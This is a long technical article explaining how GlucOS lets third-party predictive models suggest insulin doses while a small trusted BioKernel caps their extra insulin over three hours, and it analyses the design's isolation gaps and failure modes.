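# Running Third-Party Predictive Models on Medical Devices Outside the Trusted Computing Base

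## Insulin pumps, predictive models and the trusted computing base

Automated insulin delivery treats type 1 diabetes with software that reads a glucose sensor on the body and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. The software can react to the latest reading, or it can forecast glucose levels and act early. Forecasting could improve control, but the most powerful forecasting models are hard to inspect, and a wrong dose of insulin can kill. One way to use these models anyway is to let anyone supply the model but have a small, separate trusted component check each dose the model calculates and reduce or refuse it if necessary before the pump acts. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, built such a system, GlucOS, and one person has used it to dose insulin in daily life.

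### The disease and the devices

Insulin is the hormone that lets muscle, fat and many other tissues take up glucose from the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that produce it. Glucose builds up in the blood while the tissues get too little, so the person has to take synthetic insulin. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024, last revised October 2025) puts the number of people with the condition at 8.4 million worldwide.

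Treatment aims to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Glucose below 70, called hypoglycaemia, deprives the brain of fuel and can lead to seizure, coma and death. Hyperglycaemia, which is glucose above 180, damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves over years. Researchers score a treatment by its time in range, the share of time glucose stays between those limits, and the American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 per cent.

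Without automation, people with diabetes have to control their own blood glucose. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, by Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, describes a routine of up to nine or ten glucose checks a day. A slow, steady flow of insulin, called the basal rate, offsets the glucose that the liver releases continuously. Before a meal, the person estimates how much carbohydrate it contains and uses that to calculate a larger single dose, called a bolus. Exercise, fever and stress all change insulin sensitivity, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, so a dose that was correct one day may be too much the next.

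Automating insulin delivery takes a sensor, a pump and a controller. The sensor, a continuous glucose monitor, sits under the skin and sends a reading every five minutes. Venugopalan and colleagues allow for an error of up to 10 per cent in ordinary use. In the predecessor of GlucOS, described in King's *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (2024), the pump accepts three commands for injecting insulin: deliver a given amount at once, set the basal rate, or override that rate for a limited time. The controller in these systems is an app on a phone. In an open loop, the app only gives advice and the person injects the insulin. In a closed loop, the app commands the pump directly. Nazzal, Alalfi and Cordy point out in *A Survey on the Verification and Validation of Artificial Pancreas Software Systems* that a closed loop with no limit on the insulin it pumps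 is prone to overdose.

Each cycle of the closed loop starts when a glucose reading arrives. The controller combines it with recent readings and the record of insulin already delivered, calculates how far the body's insulin need differs from the basal rate, and sends the pump a temporary rate for the next 30 minutes. Five minutes later, the next reading arrives and a new command replaces the old one. King favors temporary rates because a software fault that sets the same rate twice changes nothing, whereas a bolus sent twice doubles the dose. The temporary rate also expires if the phone loses contact with the pump, which then returns to the basal rate. King caps the pump at four times the basal rate, a practice adopted from open-source systems.

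### Why insulin is hard to control

Kushner and colleagues compare controlling glucose with an insulin pump to cruise control in a car, except that the pump has no brake. Insulin only lowers glucose, and glucagon, the hormone that raises it, did not exist in a shelf-stable form when they wrote. The controller can therefore respond to low glucose only by stopping insulin delivery and letting the liver slowly make up the difference. Insulin already infused under the skin cannot be removed. It reaches its peak effect after about 75 minutes and acts for three to five hours, and Venugopalan and colleagues allow up to six hours for complete absorption.

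Because of this delay, a controller has to track the insulin it has already delivered. For example, if each unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a reading of 210, which is 100 above the target of 110, calls for two units. Five minutes later the reading is still about 210 because the insulin has hardly begun to act. A controller that used only the reading would deliver two more units, and after half an hour it would have delivered about 12 units where two were enough. The software therefore estimates the insulin on board, meaning insulin already delivered that has not yet acted, from the time since each dose and the known course of insulin's action. It then subtracts this amount from the new dose. Every later safety calculation depends on this simple estimate.

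King and Venugopalan et al. both stress that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. A person short of insulin usually has time to notice the high readings, find the fault and inject by hand. A person with too much has one remedy, eating sugar, and must be awake to use it. A designer who must choose between the two errors will therefore choose too little insulin. That is still harmful, because without insulin the body burns fat and produces acidic ketones, and untreated ketoacidosis can be fatal.

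### One dinner, two controllers

Suppose the same person eats dinner at 7:00, with glucose at 110 and a basal rate of one unit per hour, and does not tell the device about the meal. A reactive controller cannot respond until the readings climb, perhaps at 7:20. The insulin it then orders acts most strongly at about 8:35. Meanwhile, glucose from the food enters the blood, and the person spends much of the evening above 180. Glucose may later fall too low, because insulin given in proportion to a surge keeps lowering glucose well after the surge has ended, as Kushner and colleagues note.

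A predictive controller could have learned that this person eats at about seven. It would start at half past six and deliver two units of insulin before the meal. The insulin's effect would peak at about a quarter to eight, as glucose from the food enters the blood, so the rise in blood glucose would be smaller and shorter. The benefit comes entirely from better timing, which matters a lot because insulin acts so slowly.

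If the person works late and skips dinner, the two units have no meal to cover. With nothing to offset them, they would lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, from 110 to 10. Less than one unit is enough to reach the hypoglycaemic threshold of 70. The controller can suspend the basal flow once the readings fall, but at this person's settings that withholds only one unit per hour, and the insulin already under the skin keeps acting. The reactive controller would not have given this dose, because it never doses for food that no sensor has registered.

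Devices can avoid part of the dilemma by asking the user about meals in advance. In King's system, the user enters the carbohydrate before eating and confirms a suggested bolus, so insulin delivery starts before the meal. This works as long as people remember to do it and count correctly at every meal and snack. Prediction is most useful for people who struggle with this routine, and on days when it fails.

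According to Venugopalan and colleagues, commercial and open-source systems already make predictions with methods such as linear regression or model predictive control, which uses explicit equations for the body. None uses a deep neural network, although such networks have performed well in research. They attribute this to the fact that people can check the older methods against physiology, but can't do the same for a network because its forecast comes from many fitted numbers. The hand-written alternatives are not easy to check either. The core dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192 lines of code, 63 inputs and settings, and 90 branch statements.

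### Outside the trusted computing base

Computer security has long dealt with components that nobody can fully check by designing systems so that nothing vital depends on them. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount "that can misbehave without affecting security". "Trusted" here means that a component can do harm if it is wrong, which is why engineers want the trusted part to be small.

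A program can safely fetch a signed message from an untrusted server over an untrusted connection, because a short calculation at the receiving end immediately shows whether the signature is genuine. Only that calculation and its keys need to be correct. Insulin dosing fits this pattern imperfectly. Whether two units at 6:30 pm is the right dose depends on whether the patient eats dinner, which no check at 6:30 can settle. A trusted component can only establish that the dose would be survivable if the forecast behind it turned out to be wrong.

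The component that does the checking is a reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea for computers that people with different security clearances had to share. Some of those users could write and run programs of their own, and Anderson assumed that one of them might be hostile. The monitor stands between every program and everything that the program might touch, and compares each request with a list of what that user may do. Anderson attached three requirements:

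- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- Every request goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's argument relied heavily on the third requirement, that the monitor be small enough to verify. One operating system of the time, with its supporting software, contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and he judged that no one could show that much code to be correct. By the same standard, a neural network could hardly serve as the monitor on an insulin pump, though it could be the program being monitored. GlucOS uses this arrangement, running the forecasting model outside the trusted computing base while a simpler trusted controller bounds its doses.

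Keeping a predictive model outside the trusted computing base is meant to ensure that the patient's safety does not depend on the model being right or honest. How well the treatment works still depends on the model. Lampson and colleagues note that when an untrusted component fails, the system may refuse access it should have granted, though it will not grant access it should have refused. A wrongful refusal is a nuisance on a file server, but on an insulin pump it means the patient does not get insulin they need. The trusted part must therefore also be able to treat the patient tolerably well without the model.

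Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that someone protects the equipment and communication lines, and that the hardware works. For an insulin pump, this means assuming that only authorized people can change the settings, that the radio link is secure, and that the sensor and pump mechanism work. Even a flawless monitor can approve a lethal dose if the glucose reading it receives is false.

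### Four ways for a model to fail

A model outside the trusted computing base can fail in several ways, and the usual safeguards, such as testing and vetting the supplier, work better against some failures than others.

A bad forecast is usually a mistake rather than an attack. Food, exercise, stress, puberty and even the weather change how the body handles glucose, so a model that did well in testing can still forecast badly on a day unlike its training data. Many of these errors lead to too little insulin, and they are not deliberately timed for when the person is least able to respond.

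A model with a hidden malicious function can forecast well for months and then request far too much insulin at three in the morning. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) describes the equivalent in the software of the time, a "trap door" that someone plants in a program and that a particular string of input later sets off. For a dosing model, the trigger could be a date or an unusual run of glucose readings. Testing gives little assurance that a model has no such trigger. Anderson's first volume discusses teams that companies and agencies hired to break into their own systems, and concludes that when such a team finds nothing, the security of the system is still unknown.

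A third possibility is that the model's code is correct and its supplier honest, but someone has falsified its input data. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, readings that are 100 mg/dL too high lead the model to request two units too many. If only the model's copy of the data is false, the trusted part still has the true readings and can judge the request against them. If the sensor itself is compromised, the model and the trusted part both work from the same false readings. Venugopalan and colleagues exclude this second case by considering only sensors and pumps that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved, and assuming that this hardware is not attacked, though it is subject to normal measurement error.

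A model with no other defect can still be wrong for a patient if it was fitted to someone else. For example, a child whose glucose falls by 60 mg/dL per unit of insulin might use a model fitted to an adult whose glucose falls by 30. At a reading of 200 and a target of 110, the model requests three units, which is right for the adult but would lower the child's glucose by 180, to 20 mg/dL. Allowing outside models makes this mismatch more likely, since people will swap models that worked for a friend, and a supplier's good reputation does not prevent it.

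A reference monitor does not have to tell these cases apart. It examines only the request, so nobody needs to prove that a model is benign, or even to understand it. But the monitor's limit must then be safe against the worst of the four. A benign model will seldom request the maximum for long, but a malicious one can request it at every turn of the loop, all night. A cap on the pump's rate looks weak against such a model. At four times a basal rate of one unit per hour, the pump could deliver three surplus units every hour, and each hour's surplus would be enough to lower this person's glucose by 150 mg/dL. The limit has to cover the total that builds up over hours, while still allowing the early doses that make prediction useful.

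Patients or outside developers can supply the model only if the trusted part checks every dose against a limit that keeps the patient alive even when the model is hostile. That limit must still leave a good model room to help. The trusted part's assumptions about the body, the sensor and the pump must also be correct, because the patient's safety depends on its checks when the model is wrong.

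## How the trusted and untrusted software are divided

In GlucOS, a single iPhone app, the BioKernel, determines every automatic insulin dose. It holds the radio connections to the sensor and the pump, and it contains the reactive safe model, a simple controller that doses only for glucose the sensor has already measured. The predictive model only sends the BioKernel a suggested rate. Many other features that people expect from a diabetes app run in separate apps that read the BioKernel's logs.

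### One five-minute cycle

At half past six, the person who eats dinner at seven has a glucose of 110 and a basal rate of one unit per hour. The sensor sends its reading over Bluetooth, which prompts iOS, the phone's operating system, to wake the BioKernel. The BioKernel sends both models the same recent glucose readings and insulin doses. Each model then independently calculates a temporary rate for the next 30 minutes. The reactive safe model finds no excess glucose and returns the basal rate of one unit per hour, while the predictive model predicts dinner and returns four.

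The BioKernel then adds up how far the predictive model's insulin has departed from the reactive safe model's over the past three hours. If the dose limit allows four units per hour, the BioKernel accepts that rate. Otherwise, it cuts the rate to what the limit allows. It also checks that the final rate is not negative and does not exceed the maximum in the user's settings, and it sets the rate to zero if measured or predicted glucose is at or below a shut-off threshold. A pump driver, which turns commands into radio messages, then programs the pump, and the BioKernel logs what it did.

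Venugopalan and colleagues timed this loop for eleven months on the iPhone 14 of Bob, their name for the one person who doses insulin with GlucOS. A cycle took 4.3 seconds on average. The predictive model took 2.2 seconds, communication with the sensor and pump took almost half the total, and the safety logic took 0.019 seconds. Checking the model therefore adds almost no time to a loop that has five minutes to finish. About 3.5 per cent of cycles failed, or roughly ten a day, mostly because the phone could not reach the pump. The 30-minute temporary rates are long enough to bridge a missed cycle.

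### Inside and outside the boundary

Venugopalan and colleagues give the size of the trusted computing base as 5,100 lines of code, which is the size of the BioKernel. Under their own assumptions, however, the patient's safety depends on much more than the BioKernel.

| Component | What it does | What happens if it is faulty or hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside** | | |
| BioKernel | Runs the reactive safe model, checks requests, commands the pump | A wrong dose can reach the patient |
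| Swift's type system | Stops code in the app from misusing memory | One part of the app could overwrite another |
| iOS | Keeps apps apart, stores settings and dose records | Every check could work from false records |
| Sensor and its driver | Supply glucose readings | Both models dose for the wrong glucose |
| Pump | Delivers insulin | Nothing downstream can correct it |
| **Outside** | | |
| Predictive model | Requests a rate every five minutes | The BioKernel limits the rate |
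| Model training | Fits new models to logged data | The resulting model meets the same limit |
| Statistics apps | Display past glucose | They can mislead the user but not command the pump |
| Meal-dosing agent | Suggests insulin for a meal | The user has to notice a bad suggestion |
| Replay tools | Recalculate past decisions and compare them with the log | They miss an error or raise a false alarm |

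GlucOS keeps the 14,500-line pump driver outside the trusted computing base by comparing the driver's radio messages with the BioKernel's commands. The sensor driver is much simpler, at 1,900 lines, and Venugopalan and colleagues trust it for now but plan to verify it.

Line counts for such systems depend heavily on which code is included. King counted 4,600 lines in the first BioKernel and 39,800 in Loop, an open-source insulin app with more features. Both figures leave out 70,100 lines of drivers and LoopKit, a library that the two apps share. The comparison is still useful, because a small team can read 5,000 lines closely but not 40,000. However, iOS is far larger than all of this code together, and no diabetes researcher can inspect it. Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to analyse completely, and the BioKernel comes close to that only if iOS is left out.

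The meal-dosing agent, like the predictive model, runs outside the trusted computing base, but under different rules. In King's design, an outside app that proposes a meal dose opens a BioKernel screen that shows the amount and lets the user change it. After the user presses "Deliver", the phone checks their face before the pump acts. This stops an app from dosing without the user's knowledge. It does little to prevent a plausible but wrong dose, such as six units for a meal that needs three, because the user has probably opened the app to avoid calculating the dose themselves.

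The replay tool adds safety from outside the trusted boundary. King wrote it as a second version of the dosing algorithm in a different language, Python. It recalculates each decision from the log and warns the user if the results differ. A wrong insulin dose takes hours to do its full harm, so a check that runs some minutes late can still be useful. Because the tool is separate from the BioKernel, King could add many extra tests to it without adding any code to the BioKernel.

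### How the design changed

King's first version, the Metabolic Operating System, began dosing Bob's insulin in November 2023 and had no outside dosing model. The BioKernel's own controller made every automatic decision, and outside apps handled food entry, alerts, replay and the analysis of settings. King worried mainly about attacks from other apps and from the network. He also expected to need less prediction because new insulins reach the blood up to 30 per cent faster, which would let a controller "simply react rather than predict".

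That view soon changed. Bob started using a neural network to dose insulin at the end of January 2024. *Adaptability, Extensibility and Simplicity of the MetabolicOS*, an undated draft by Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King with data up to March of that year, opened the dosing decision to outside algorithms. It describes a scale from a fixed algorithm, which is the safest and least flexible choice, to arbitrary code. The draft takes a middle position and allows users to bring any algorithm that is "purely functional" apart from setting the pump. A purely functional program calculates an output from its inputs and changes nothing else, so it cannot write files, alter records or contact a server. Bob tried four algorithms in three and a half months under this arrangement.

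Venugopalan and colleagues used the name GlucOS on a poster at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. By then, they saw the model itself as the main threat. An early version of their preprint covers attack logic hidden inside a model. It also covers an attack on a benign model, in which someone serves the user food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, changing the sensor readings in a way that pushes the model towards a harmful dose. Separating the software would not prevent this attack, since every component is working as designed, but a limit on the dose still applies.

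The early version of GlucOS gave malicious pump drivers and malicious models equal weight. The October 2025 revision moved the drivers to an appendix and concentrated on dosing models of any kind, including large sets of hand-written rules. MobiSys, a mobile computing conference, published GlucOS in June 2026. By July 2025, Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model similar to the one in OpenAPS. The architecture is designed to allow such swaps, but this one also changed the untrusted part from what was mostly a file of numbers into a program.

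### The alerts and the canoe trip

The code that warns users of approaching low glucose has run in three different places. King first put it in its own phone app, which was supposed to run every five minutes. But iOS controls when background apps run, and it sometimes delayed this one by an hour or more. Bob missed several alerts and lost trust in the system, so King moved the code to a server that read the BioKernel's logs over the internet.

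In four weeks of early 2024, the server sent 68 of the 70 alerts that a perfectly connected version would have sent. Network failures caused both misses, and Bob's glucose did not fall too low either time. The MetabolicOS draft calls this performance adequate, partly because the sensor maker's own app sounds an alarm from readings on the phone. But in a later study, a participant lost the internet connection on a canoe trip and could not receive any predictive alerts.

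Venugopalan and colleagues wanted to keep the alerts in a separate app and pass it the readings directly, but found that iOS has no suitable way for two apps to do this. They therefore moved the alerting code into the BioKernel, which iOS wakes reliably because a Bluetooth device sends it messages. They acknowledge that this breaks their principle of separation. The trusted base now includes code that never commands the pump, and an error in that code could disturb the code that does. They kept the addition small by predicting with linear regression, which fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings, and by reusing functions the BioKernel already had. The BioKernel grew by only about 500 lines between King's paper and the later preprint, including the net effect of all other changes.

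This code went where it did because of the limits of the phone's operating system. The same limits apply to a predictive model, which also has to run every five minutes on the latest readings.

### Where the model actually runs

Placing a model outside the trusted computing base can mean that the BioKernel treats the model's output as untrusted, or that the model's code is isolated from the BioKernel. GlucOS clearly treats the output as untrusted, but the evidence that it isolates the code is weak.

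A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system and processor keep other programs from reading or changing. If the model runs in its own process, a fault in the model stays there. Venugopalan and colleagues do not state which process runs the model. The MetabolicOS draft shows the dosing algorithm in a separate application that reads the event logs, but in the later preprint the BioKernel sends the history to the model directly, and the 2.2 seconds of prediction count as part of the BioKernel's loop. Venugopalan and colleagues also suspect that iOS slows the loop to save power, which suggests that the model runs on the phone. Since they found no good way to pass data between apps, and iOS does not run other background apps on time, the model most likely runs inside the BioKernel's process.

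How much this matters depends on what the outside party supplies. A trained neural network consists of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and a description of how to combine them. Trusted code reads the weights, multiplies and adds them in a fixed order, and produces a rate. The weights cannot open a network connection or write to a file, because the code that reads them never does either. The calculation also takes about the same time on every run. Maliciously chosen weights can produce a dangerous rate, but the dose limit is there to catch it.

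Loading such a file still needs some care. Some model formats, including Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, and a very large network could exhaust the phone's memory. A loader can avoid both problems by accepting only plain arrays of numbers up to a fixed size, and it would be simple enough to review easily.

A third-party program has no such natural bounds. If it runs inside the BioKernel's process, it can attempt anything the BioKernel is allowed to do. The draft's rule that algorithms must be purely functional would prevent most of this, but the draft does not explain what enforces the rule, and Swift's compiler does not check whether a function has side effects. Someone would have to read every model's code, or the system would have to run the model in a confined environment. OpenAPS-style rules, the kind of model Bob now uses, illustrate the difficulty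 because their code is long and users keep asking for additions to it. Bob's version presumably came from people he trusts, but a third-party model could come from a stranger.

### Risks that a dose check does not cover

Venugopalan and colleagues define security as the integrity of insulin dosing, meaning that the patient gets the right dose despite attacks and errors. This definition excludes privacy. It also excludes availability, meaning that the loop keeps running, except where a failure of the loop leads to a wrong dose. An untrusted model can harm both privacy and availability without ever requesting an unusual rate.

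Dosing models raise privacy concerns because they need recent glucose readings and insulin doses, and months of such data show when a person eats, sleeps, exercises and falls ill. A program inside the BioKernel could send this information elsewhere, because the app needs internet access to upload its logs, but a model that is only a set of weights could not. The logs are also a privacy risk. King originally kept everything on the phone, partly for privacy, and moved the logs to a cloud service only because of the trouble with background apps. GlucOS stores no personally identifiable information there, and only the researchers had access for the study. If outside developers are to train models on these logs or build apps that read them, more people will need access, and a dose limit does not restrict what they do with the data.

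A model could also stall the loop by never returning an answer. If the BioKernel waits for one, it sends the pump no new command. The pump then falls back to the basal rate, which is usually safe, just as it does when it loses contact with the phone.

A hostile model could still cause harm with doses that all pass the dose limit check. The limit lets a predictive model deliver up to three hours of basal insulin in advance, which is three units for the person in the example, because the body's own glucose production should use up the surplus if no meal arrives. This works only if the BioKernel then holds back the basal flow while the surplus acts. If the model uses its full allowance and then hangs, the pump goes back to delivering one unit per hour. That covers the glucose the body produces, so nothing offsets the three extra units, which are enough to lower glucose by 150 mg/dL. The predictive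 alerts might fail at the same time, since they now run in the same app, but the sensor maker's separate app would still sound its alarm.

A time limit would remove most of this danger. The BioKernel could calculate the reactive safe model's rate first, and send that rate if the predictive model has not returned a result within, say, 30 seconds. Venugopalan and colleagues describe how GlucOS handles missing sensor readings and a faulty pump driver, but they do not describe a fallback for a model that fails to return a result. Even with a time limit, code in the same process could crash the whole app or use so much computing time that iOS shuts the app down.

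Corrupted memory is the most serious of these risks, because it can cause the trusted software itself to overdose the patient. Suppose glucose is at 210 mg/dL and the BioKernel has just delivered the two units of insulin needed to lower it to 110. A hostile program in the same process erases the record of that dose. The reactive safe model then receives a reading of 210 with no insulin on board, and correctly calculates from those inputs that the person needs two units. Together, the four units would lower glucose by 200, to 10 mg/dL. The dose limit would not prevent this, because it compares the predictive model with a baseline that is itself wrong. The hostile program could also raise the limit, change the approved rate after the check, or skip the check and call the pump driver directly. This would violate Anderson's requirements that nobody can tamper with the monitor and that every request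 goes through it.

Swift makes such tampering harder, since ordinary Swift code cannot write to arbitrary memory. This is one reason GlucOS includes the type system among its assumptions. But programmers can bypass these protections, and Swift code can call code in older languages that lack them. The BioKernel also keeps its records in ordinary files on the phone. iOS prevents other apps from changing those files, but it does not protect them from other code in the same app.

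### Stronger isolation

Running the model in a separate process would deal with most of these problems. The BioKernel would send it the recent history as a message and receive a rate in return. If the model crashed or hung, the BioKernel would continue with the reactive safe model. Venugopalan and colleagues compare their architecture to secure web browsers, which run untrusted code in processes separate from the browser's core.

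In his first system, King ran Loop, a complete insulin-dosing app written by other people, as a separate app beside the BioKernel. Because Loop expects to control a sensor and a pump, King gave it simulated ones that took their data from the event logs. Bob could use Loop's forecasts and meal calculator, while its 39,800 lines of code stayed out of the process that commanded the real pump. However, Bob had to approve each dose Loop suggested, so it could not dose automatically, and it depended on the logs in the cloud. GlucOS lets predictive models dose without human approval, but apparently gave up the separate process to do so. Neither system has a model that doses automatically while isolated in its own process.

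Putting the model in a separate iPhone app does not fully protect the insulin pump. King found that iOS grants Bluetooth access as a single broad permission, so any app that has it can reach the pump. A hostile model packaged as its own app could ask for this permission on some pretext, then try to bypass the BioKernel and command the pump. The formal proofs for GlucOS assume that only the BioKernel issues bolus commands, but under this permission system, whether that is true depends partly on what else the user has installed. King would like iOS to have specific permissions for devices such as pumps and glucose sensors.

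A sandbox isolates a program more than a separate process does, because it also restricts which operating system services the program can use. A dosing model needs no network, files or Bluetooth, so its sandbox could block all of them. Sandboxes can also work inside a single process. WebAssembly, a format that browsers use for running downloaded programs, confines a program to its own block of memory, and the software that runs it can stop the program after a set number of steps. This would suit rule-based models on a phone, where starting another process is difficult. The software that runs the sandbox would then be part of the trusted base, and it could easily be larger than the BioKernel. Venugopalan and colleagues similarly criticize existing apps that embed the OpenAPS algorithm in a web component, because this adds complexity and gives attackers more ways to attack.

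All of these arrangements still rely on iOS. A dedicated controller could instead run a separation kernel, a very small operating system core that mainly keeps programs apart and controls which of them can communicate. The best-known suitable kernel, seL4, has roughly 10,000 lines of code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. With seL4, the BioKernel and the model could run in separate compartments, with one permitted channel between them for the history and the requested rate. The trusted base would then be small enough for people to examine nearly all of it. But users cannot install such a kernel underneath iOS on their own phones, so they would have to carry another device, and somebody would have to rewrite the drivers for it.

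Secure hardware can protect the trusted part even if the phone's operating system fails. Many phones have a separate processor for sensitive work, but Apple lets outside apps use the one in its phones only for handling cryptographic keys, so the BioKernel could not run there. The pump is a more promising place, because it already enforces its maximum rate and ends temporary rates without the phone's help. Neither rule limits the total dose over several hours. Only the manufacturer could make the pump also keep its own count of recent insulin and stop delivery at a safe total, but this would protect the patient from a hostile model that had taken over the whole phone.

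## How the trusted part limits the model's doses

GlucOS lets a predictive model deliver up to a fixed amount more insulin than the reactive safe model. This dose limit applies to the total over three hours, so a single large dose can pass if the model has dosed cautiously until then. Venugopalan and colleagues base the limit on what they present as their main insight, which is that correct dosing algorithms differ only in when they deliver insulin. Over a long enough period, such as the time the body takes to digest a meal and absorb its glucose, all of them deliver the same amount.

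### Equal totals, different timing

On their 2024 poster, Venugopalan and colleagues explain the claim in terms of a single day, in which the food a person eats requires a fixed amount of insulin. The reasoning is a simple balance:

change in glucose = glucose added − (insulin sensitivity × insulin that acts)

Food and the liver add glucose to the blood. If a period begins and ends at the same glucose level, the insulin that acted must equal the glucose added divided by the insulin sensitivity, whatever the order of the doses.

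The person who eats dinner at seven has a basal rate of one unit per hour and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit. The basal rate offsets the 50 mg/dL of glucose that the liver adds each hour. If dinner adds another 200 mg/dL in total, the body receives 500 mg/dL between 6:30 pm and 12:30 am and needs ten units of insulin. A reactive controller delivers six units of basal insulin, plus four more once the readings climb. A predictive controller delivers the same six, plus two before the meal and two after it. Both have used ten units if they bring glucose back to 110 mg/dL with no surplus insulin left to act.

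The balance assumes constant insulin sensitivity, but exercise changes it. Venugopalan and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes twice as sensitive to insulin while jogging. Two units that act during the jog then lower glucose by 200 mg/dL, as much as four units at rest. An algorithm whose insulin acts during the jog therefore needs to give less in total than one whose insulin acts afterwards, and both could be correct. King notes that exercise can reduce the need for insulin for up to 48 hours.

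During some exercise, the reactive controller is less accurate than the model. In the MetabolicOS draft, Venugopalan and colleagues describe how lifting weights first raises Bob's glucose and then lowers it. A reactive controller doses for the rise, and that insulin is still acting when glucose falls on its own. A model that had learned this pattern would correctly deliver less insulin in total.

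Illness usually has the opposite effect. Suppose a fever raises the person's basal need from 1 to 1.5 units per hour. The reactive controller delivers the extra insulin only after glucose has risen, while a model that recognized the illness early could deliver half a unit per hour more from the start, or 1.5 units more over three hours. The gap between their totals narrows as the reactive controller responds, but for the first few hours it is larger than the timing of one meal would produce.

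Equal totals also do not show that an algorithm is good, because it can deliver the right amount of insulin every day and still leave the patient with poor control. Compared with a model that held glucose steady at 110 mg/dL, one that held it at 160 would, by the balance above, use one unit less on the way up and then the same amount each day. At still higher levels it would use less, because the kidneys start to pass glucose into the urine.

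The claim is thus an approximation that works best for meals on an ordinary day. The dose limit still protects against an overdose, because it bounds the extra insulin whether or not the totals agree. Equal totals matter because they make a tight limit practical. If good models mostly deliver the same insulin earlier, they need only a modest amount in advance, so a tight limit will not often restrict them.

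### The reactive safe model

The reactive safe model supplies the baseline that the head start needs. It uses the sensor's glucose readings, the pump's record of past doses, a standard curve for how insulin acts over time, and a few settings for the patient. It does not use meal entries or meal forecasts. Venugopalan and colleagues wanted it to rely only on data that the devices measure automatically, and to use the calculation that people with diabetes already do by hand.

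For the person in the example, a reading of 210 calls for two units of insulin. If half a unit from an earlier correction has yet to act, 1.5 more are needed. Delivering that over the next 30 minutes takes three units per hour on top of the basal rate of one, so the controller sets the pump to four. After five minutes, the pump has delivered a quarter of a unit beyond the basal flow. The controller counts that quarter unit as insulin on board and lowers the rate to 3.5, even if the reading is still 210.

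Control engineers call this a proportional controller because the correction is proportional to the distance from the target. King's first version was of this kind and asked the user for only two settings, the minimum basal rate and the insulin sensitivity. Bob's readings showed a known weakness of this design, which is that glucose can settle at the wrong level. If the basal setting is one unit per hour and the body needs only 0.8, the controller delivers 0.8 only when glucose is below the target, because only then does it subtract insulin. Glucose therefore stays below the target.

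GlucOS now uses a PID controller. Its proportional term responds to the present error, its integral term to errors that have built up over time, and its derivative term to how fast the error is changing. The integral term corrects the weakness King found, because a small error that lasts for hours adds up until the controller changes the rate. In the June 2024 version of their preprint, Venugopalan and colleagues also had the system re-estimate the patient's settings weekly from three weeks of data, and the PID controller refined them in between. They reported that the insulin calculation took only 25 lines of code.

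A proportional controller makes no guesses about food. It doses only for glucose that is already there, and it can go seriously wrong only if its settings or its data are wrong. The MetabolicOS draft overstates this safety when it claims that such a controller "can never put the user at risk." Two units for a reading of 210 mg/dL are correct for someone sitting down, but would lower glucose by 200 mg/dL if the person went for a jog that doubled their insulin sensitivity.

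The two models also affect each other because both work from the same patient's history. When the predictive model delivers insulin early, the reactive safe model counts that insulin as on board and lowers its own rate. The dose limit depends on this drop in the baseline. However, the same mechanism can count ordinary dosing against the predictive model. If the user manually doses four units for a meal while glucose is normal, the safe model calculates a surplus of four units and stops basal insulin until the readings rise. A predictive model that keeps the basal rate running is then one unit per hour above the baseline.

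### Calculating the limit

Every five minutes, once both models have returned a rate, the BioKernel makes the following calculation, which Venugopalan and colleagues set out in an appendix to the October 2025 revision:

1. It adds up how much more or less insulin the pump has delivered over the past three hours than the safe model's rates would have supplied.
2. It converts both new rates into units over 30 minutes, the length of a pump command.
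3. It subtracts the safe model's units from the predictive model's.
4. If adding this difference to the three-hour sum would take the sum past an upper or lower bound, it cuts the difference to what fits.
5. It converts the remaining difference back into an hourly rate and adds it to the safe model's rate.

The upper bound is three hours of basal insulin. At one unit per hour, this gives the predictive model an allowance of three units.

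Suppose the predictive model has already used 2.4 units of its three-unit allowance. The safe model now returns 0.5 units per hour and the predictive model returns 6. Over 30 minutes, these rates come to 0.25 and 3 units, a difference of 2.75. Only 0.6 units of the allowance are left, so the BioKernel cuts the difference to 0.6 units, or 1.2 units per hour over the half hour. Adding this to the safe model's 0.5 gives a pump rate of 1.7 units per hour instead of 6.

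The predictive model still has some influence on the dose in this example, because the limit removes only the part of its request that exceeds it. In the Simplex architecture, by contrast, the simple controller takes over completely when safety is at risk.

The new rate normally runs for only five minutes before the next command replaces it. The pump delivers 0.1 units above the baseline in that time, so the sum rises to 2.5 units and the next cycle allows at most 0.5 units over half an hour. If the model keeps requesting the maximum, the remaining allowance shrinks by a sixth every cycle and the pump rate falls towards the safe model's. Counting the full 30 minutes makes the limit stricter than it would need to be if every command arrived on time, but it keeps the sum from exceeding three units if the phone loses contact with the pump and the last command runs for its full half hour.

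Insulin stops counting towards the sum three hours after delivery, and the model can use its allowance again. By then, the liver has released about as much glucose as the early insulin can clear, even if the user never ate the dinner the model dosed for. The MetabolicOS draft describes this as letting the model "borrow insulin from the future".

A model can also regain part of its allowance sooner by delivering less than the baseline. Suppose the predictive model gave two units before dinner, and half an hour into the meal its rate is one unit per hour while the safe model's is three. Over the next half hour, it delivers one unit less than the safe model would, so the sum falls from two to one and the predictive model has one more unit available for dessert.

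Because the bound is a multiple of the basal rate, it adapts to the patient. A child with a basal rate of 0.3 units per hour has an allowance of 0.9 units. Before anything offsets it, the allowance can lower glucose by at most three times the basal rate times the insulin sensitivity. This is how much the liver would raise glucose in three hours if no insulin acted. A period longer than three hours would let a good model give more insulin before a large meal, but would increase the maximum fall in glucose proportionally.

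### The worst case within the limit

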